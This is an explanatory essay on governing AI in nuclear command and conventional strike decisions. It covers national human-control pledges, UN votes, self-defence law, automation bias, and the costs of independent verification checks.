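In 2021 a US commission on AI recommended restricting its use in decisions to fire nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that defence officials found the idea weird at the time. The United States still included one sentence on it in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, promising to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain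 and France adopted similar wording the same year.

China took longer to persuade, but on 16 November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of their meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

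| Who and when | What people must control | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Yes, if the advice is "critical" |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out "sovereign decisions" | Yes, if the advice is "critical" |
| China and the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
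| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

These five countries have made explicit pledges. A count that accepted more general remarks about keeping people in charge would be higher.

"Informing" is the most useful word in the three Western pledges, because a threat estimate informs a decision. But the pledges cover only critical actions, and somebody has to decide which actions those are. Few officials would consider summarising critical, yet a language model that shortens ten intelligence reports to one page might leave out the sentence that would have changed the president's mind.

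A "human in the loop" doesn't have to understand the algorithm's output. An operator who forwards the label "planned offensive" after two seconds still counts as one. A similar phrase, "meaningful human control", is common in the debate about autonomous weapons. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, call it alluring but vague. They also note that one algorithm's output may become another's input, so a small bias at the start can grow before a person sees the result.

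The 2024 sentence leaves out "informing". Under its wording, a government could let software recommend a launch, choose the targets and draft the order, as long as a person approved it. This is weaker than Messmer's description of the sentence as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions.

McGuire thinks a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects governments to delegate many decisions once a nuclear war has begun. Vaddi imagines a president approving a plan once and autonomous weapons then finding the individual targets. The United States has no such nuclear weapons now, but neither the American nor the Chinese pledge clearly rules them out.

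Congress has put part of the American position into law. The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy covers the last step before a launch, but not the advice leading up to it. None of these promises would apply to State A's conventional strikes.

### Votes at the United Nations

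Countries without nuclear weapons have asked for human control over more than the launch decision. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. Its preamble mentions distorted decision-making, shorter response times and misleading outputs, all of which can occur when software only gives advice.

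The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states, including Russia and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that none of the nuclear weapon states voted in favour. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

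The United States voted against a demand for human control three years after promising it. It may have done so because the resolution went further than the American promise, or because the Assembly also called the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use.

The American delegation said it voted against a broader resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States were the only nuclear-armed states to oppose that resolution. Some governments evidently accept general discussion of military AI more readily than demands about their nuclear command systems.

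ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, sees the nuclear resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. Events in 2026 support that view:

- The conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) records.
- At the Security Council in September, the United States rejected global governance of AI while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).
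- In November, a UN committee passed a Russian resolution on AI that expressly excluded military uses, CNews also reports.
- On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

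On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international compact on keeping humans in control of AI, which Britain would pursue while it leads the G20 in 2027. The proposal concerns AI in general and includes independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Disclosure would be valuable to nuclear rivals, who now learn about each other's software failures mainly through the press, if at all, but armed forces are likely to resist it more than any other part of the proposal.

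### Going to war on a prediction

The law on the resort to force does apply to A's conventional strikes. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Its response must be necessary, meaning no peaceful option would work, and proportionate, meaning it uses no more force than it takes to defeat the attack.

B's soldiers have already attacked an outpost, so A needs no prediction to justify driving them out. Missile strikes on bases far behind the border are harder to justify. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from mere frontier incidents. A raid by 150 soldiers acting without orders might be only a frontier incident. To justify the strikes, A would probably have to argue that the raid was the start of a larger attack, and its main reason for believing this is the system's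 label.

Lawyers disagree about when a state may act before an attack. Many accept the test set out in 1842 by US secretary of state Daniel Webster, that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". If A has half an hour to send a drone, it has time to deliberate and so fails the test. Others would let a state act in the last feasible window before an attack. Under that standard, A would have to show that waiting for the drone would make its defence impossible.

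Neither test specifies a probability. The action threshold for a strike can be met when the probability of an offensive is 8.3 per cent, but A would struggle to persuade anyone that such an unlikely offensive was imminent. A system could therefore recommend an unlawful strike while working as designed.

Deeks and colleagues see legitimate uses for such software. It might find a peaceful response that officials had missed, or identify the command centre whose loss would end an attack with the least force. But they doubt that governments have enough examples to train a system to predict ordinary military attacks. States have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and these differ widely. Governments also bluff. In the 1990s, for example, Iraq's troop movements towards the Kuwaiti border could look like preparation for an invasion.

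Engineers would also have to turn disputed legal ideas into code. A government that interprets self-defence broadly would choose different historical examples from a cautious one. Two systems could then produce different assessments of the same incursion because their designers disagreed about the law, although the officials using them might think the difference was about B.

After a strike, A would have to report to the Security Council and answer questions from its allies and citizens. Deeks and colleagues think none of them would accept the explanation "We went to war because the computer told us to." Governments have always kept some reasons secret, but A would have a new problem because even it could not explain the prediction.

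Deeks and colleagues suggest that a system should list the information behind its estimate, such as satellite images of troops and the rival's past behaviour. The list would help only if those items had produced the estimate.

A would do better to treat the prediction as a reason to look for evidence. Suppose its analysts then search the photographs and intercepts, and find bridging equipment and an order to advance at dawn. A can show these to other governments, and the reasons for the model's prediction no longer matter. If the search finds nothing, A has very little to justify a strike. Showing the evidence might expose a spy or reveal what A's satellites can see, but it can also win support. Deeks and colleagues think openness helped Israel persuade other states that its strike on the al Kibar facility in Syria was legitimate.

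A state that launches a mistaken strike on an algorithm's advice is still responsible for it. International law would treat the algorithm's acts like those of a human official. Deeks and colleagues reject the idea that a government could escape blame because nobody could foresee what its algorithm would do. They argue that states must test such systems beforehand, learn their limits and supervise their use.

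They add that this duty concerns the process, so an algorithm can be wrong, as a person can, without making the state legally responsible. This standard may be too lenient for a state that has fired missiles. In its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice treated necessity as an objective requirement and found the American evidence insufficient. Under the court's approach, careful testing would not make A's strikes lawful if B had planned no attack.

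State responsibility also doesn't settle who within A should answer for the mistake. The leader gave the order, but an engineer set the twenty-to-one ratio and the staff removed the caveats. Deeks and colleagues worry that opaque software could weaken parliaments that have a say in decisions on war. They also see a possible improvement, since a government that had to document its system's tests and limits would leave a better record than an official who cited experience or intuition.

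### Checking the warning

Government staff need procedures they can follow even when tired. The most useful procedure would require evidence from an independent source before any strike, because otherwise a single faulty sensor or model could start a war. Engineers have long used this safeguard in missile warning by comparing satellite data with radar data. The check delays decisions, and the second source is sometimes unavailable because of cloud or jamming.

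AI could help with the check itself. Agahi suggests using it to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and to search sensor readings for patterns that point to broken equipment. Engineers can test AI on both tasks with real launches and faults, which makes these tasks very different from predicting what B's leaders intend.

A second team with its own model could catch mistakes in the first team's assumptions, but only if the two are independent. Two independent flags would put the chance of an offensive at 45 per cent. If the second model repeats half of the first one's false alarms because the teams used the same past cases, the chance is 14 per cent. Independence is expensive because A would need two groups of experts, two sets of data and two contractors. Before buying the second model, A could run both on past incursions and count how often they make the same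 mistake.

When the algorithm is a language model, staff should ask it the same question many times and show the leader how the answers differ. If a model recommends strikes in a fifth of its answers, staff need 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once, so five runs are too few. Repeating the question costs little and takes minutes, but it doesn't help with a bias that affects every answer. Jensen and colleagues measured how much models' answers vary when a question is repeated, but not whether officials make better decisions when they see that variation.

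### Showing the assumptions and challenging them

A written record of assumptions would protect A from acting on a threshold that nobody remembers choosing. Before a strike, the staff would write down the base rate, the estimated losses from each kind of mistake and the assumed chance of nuclear war. A leader who sees that the recommendation depends on a 1 in 200 chance of nuclear war can ask what it would be at 1 in 100.

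Putting a number on soldiers' lives is politically risky. A document that did so could end a minister's career if it leaked, so officials may prefer to keep the number vague. The figures may also look more certain than they are. Deeks and colleagues note that health officials routinely analyse false positives and false negatives, while governments seem to do so much less when they decide on force. The method therefore has little record in international crises, despite its long use in medicine.

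Deeks and colleagues also want officials to train against automation bias. The experiments on aircraft identification give some hope that training works, although the cadets who did well were also better at recognising aircraft. Airports test their staff by inserting pictures of fake weapons among the X-rays of real bags. In exercises, A could similarly show its officers confident labels that its engineers know to be wrong. It would have to include correct warnings too, or the officers would learn to reject everything.

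### Limits and more time

A government could also forbid certain uses. For example, it might let software count trucks but not estimate a rival's intentions, or ban language models from briefings that a leader will read during a nuclear alert. Such limits would keep untested predictions from reaching the leader with false authority, but they would also block any useful warnings the software produced.

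Limits are difficult to enforce when AI is part of ordinary office work. An analyst who pastes a chatbot's answer into a standard report breaks the rule without anyone noticing, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. A label on all AI-generated material would help if nobody could remove it when shortening the report. B could not verify that A kept to its limits either, because the uses of a computer program can't be counted by satellite the way missile silos can.

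More decision time addresses nearly every failure, because people can use it to find errors that nobody anticipated. A could adopt a rule against striking on a threat estimate alone during the first 30 minutes. In a fast attack, A could lose the outpost and perhaps the bases behind it by waiting.

A government can make its weapons less vulnerable to attack in peacetime by building shelters, moving aircraft away from the border or keeping some nuclear weapons on submarines. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution that calls for states to take nuclear weapons off high alert, according to News India Times. A state that fears losing its weapons on the ground is unlikely to agree to this until it has a safer place to keep them.

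### Hotlines and notification

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. A hotline lets A ask B about the incursion before treating it as an offensive. In May 2025, senior Indian and Pakistani officers arranged by telephone to end the fighting between their countries. But officials have to use the line promptly. After India accidentally launched a missile in 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

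Notification means telling a rival about an exercise or a missile test before it begins. In 1986, European countries, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union agreed to announce exercises of 13,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead and to accept inspections. If B announced its September rotation in the same way, A's engineers could add the notice to the model's data, and the trucks would raise the estimate less.

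Notice of a launch still has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators thought might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the radar crew had not received the message, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

A rival can also abuse notification. Egypt disguised its preparations for the attack on Israel in October 1973 as an exercise. If A's model automatically lowered its estimate after every notice, B could send a notice before a real offensive. Inspections reduce this danger, but they require a state to let a rival's officers look around its bases.

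### Keeping the software out, or using it carefully

Some people want to keep AI entirely out of nuclear command. McGuire calls that position "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve early warning and detection. Agahi makes a more cautious case for limited use. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, so refusing software that might recognise the next fault also carries a risk.

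The case for exclusion is strongest for predictions of a rival's intentions. Crisis data are scarce, and Messmer points out that nuclear crises are rare and depend on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. Deeks and colleagues suggest that states may need to postpone systems that predict armed attacks until better data exist. A leader who has seen the label "planned offensive" also cannot easily forget it, even if an adviser explains that it is unreliable.

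The earlier figures for A show why both sides are partly right. The table applies them to all 1,000 recorded incursions, first with losses of 5 units for a mistaken strike and 100 for failing to stop an offensive, then with losses of 55 and 50, which include the risk of nuclear war. It assumes every warning source is as accurate as the model and ignores any harm caused by delay.

| Policy | Loss without nuclear risk | Loss with nuclear risk |
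|---|---|---|
| Exclude the model and never strike the bases | 1,000 | 500 |
| Strike whenever the model flags an incursion | 595 | 5,495 |
| Strike if one independent source agrees | 240 | 640 |
| Strike only if two independent sources agree | 276 | 190 |

When the nuclear risk is included, excluding the model is far better than obeying it outright and better than obeying it after one check. Using the model with two independent checks is better still. The choice between limited use and exclusion therefore depends on whether one expects officials to have the discipline to complete both checks or to strike after the first alarm.

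The result in the last row depends on the sources being independent. If each additional source repeats half of the false alarms that got past the earlier ones, the loss rises from 190 to about 1,500, three times the loss from excluding the model. A government that wants to use such software near a nuclear crisis would first have to show that its checks do not share mistakes.
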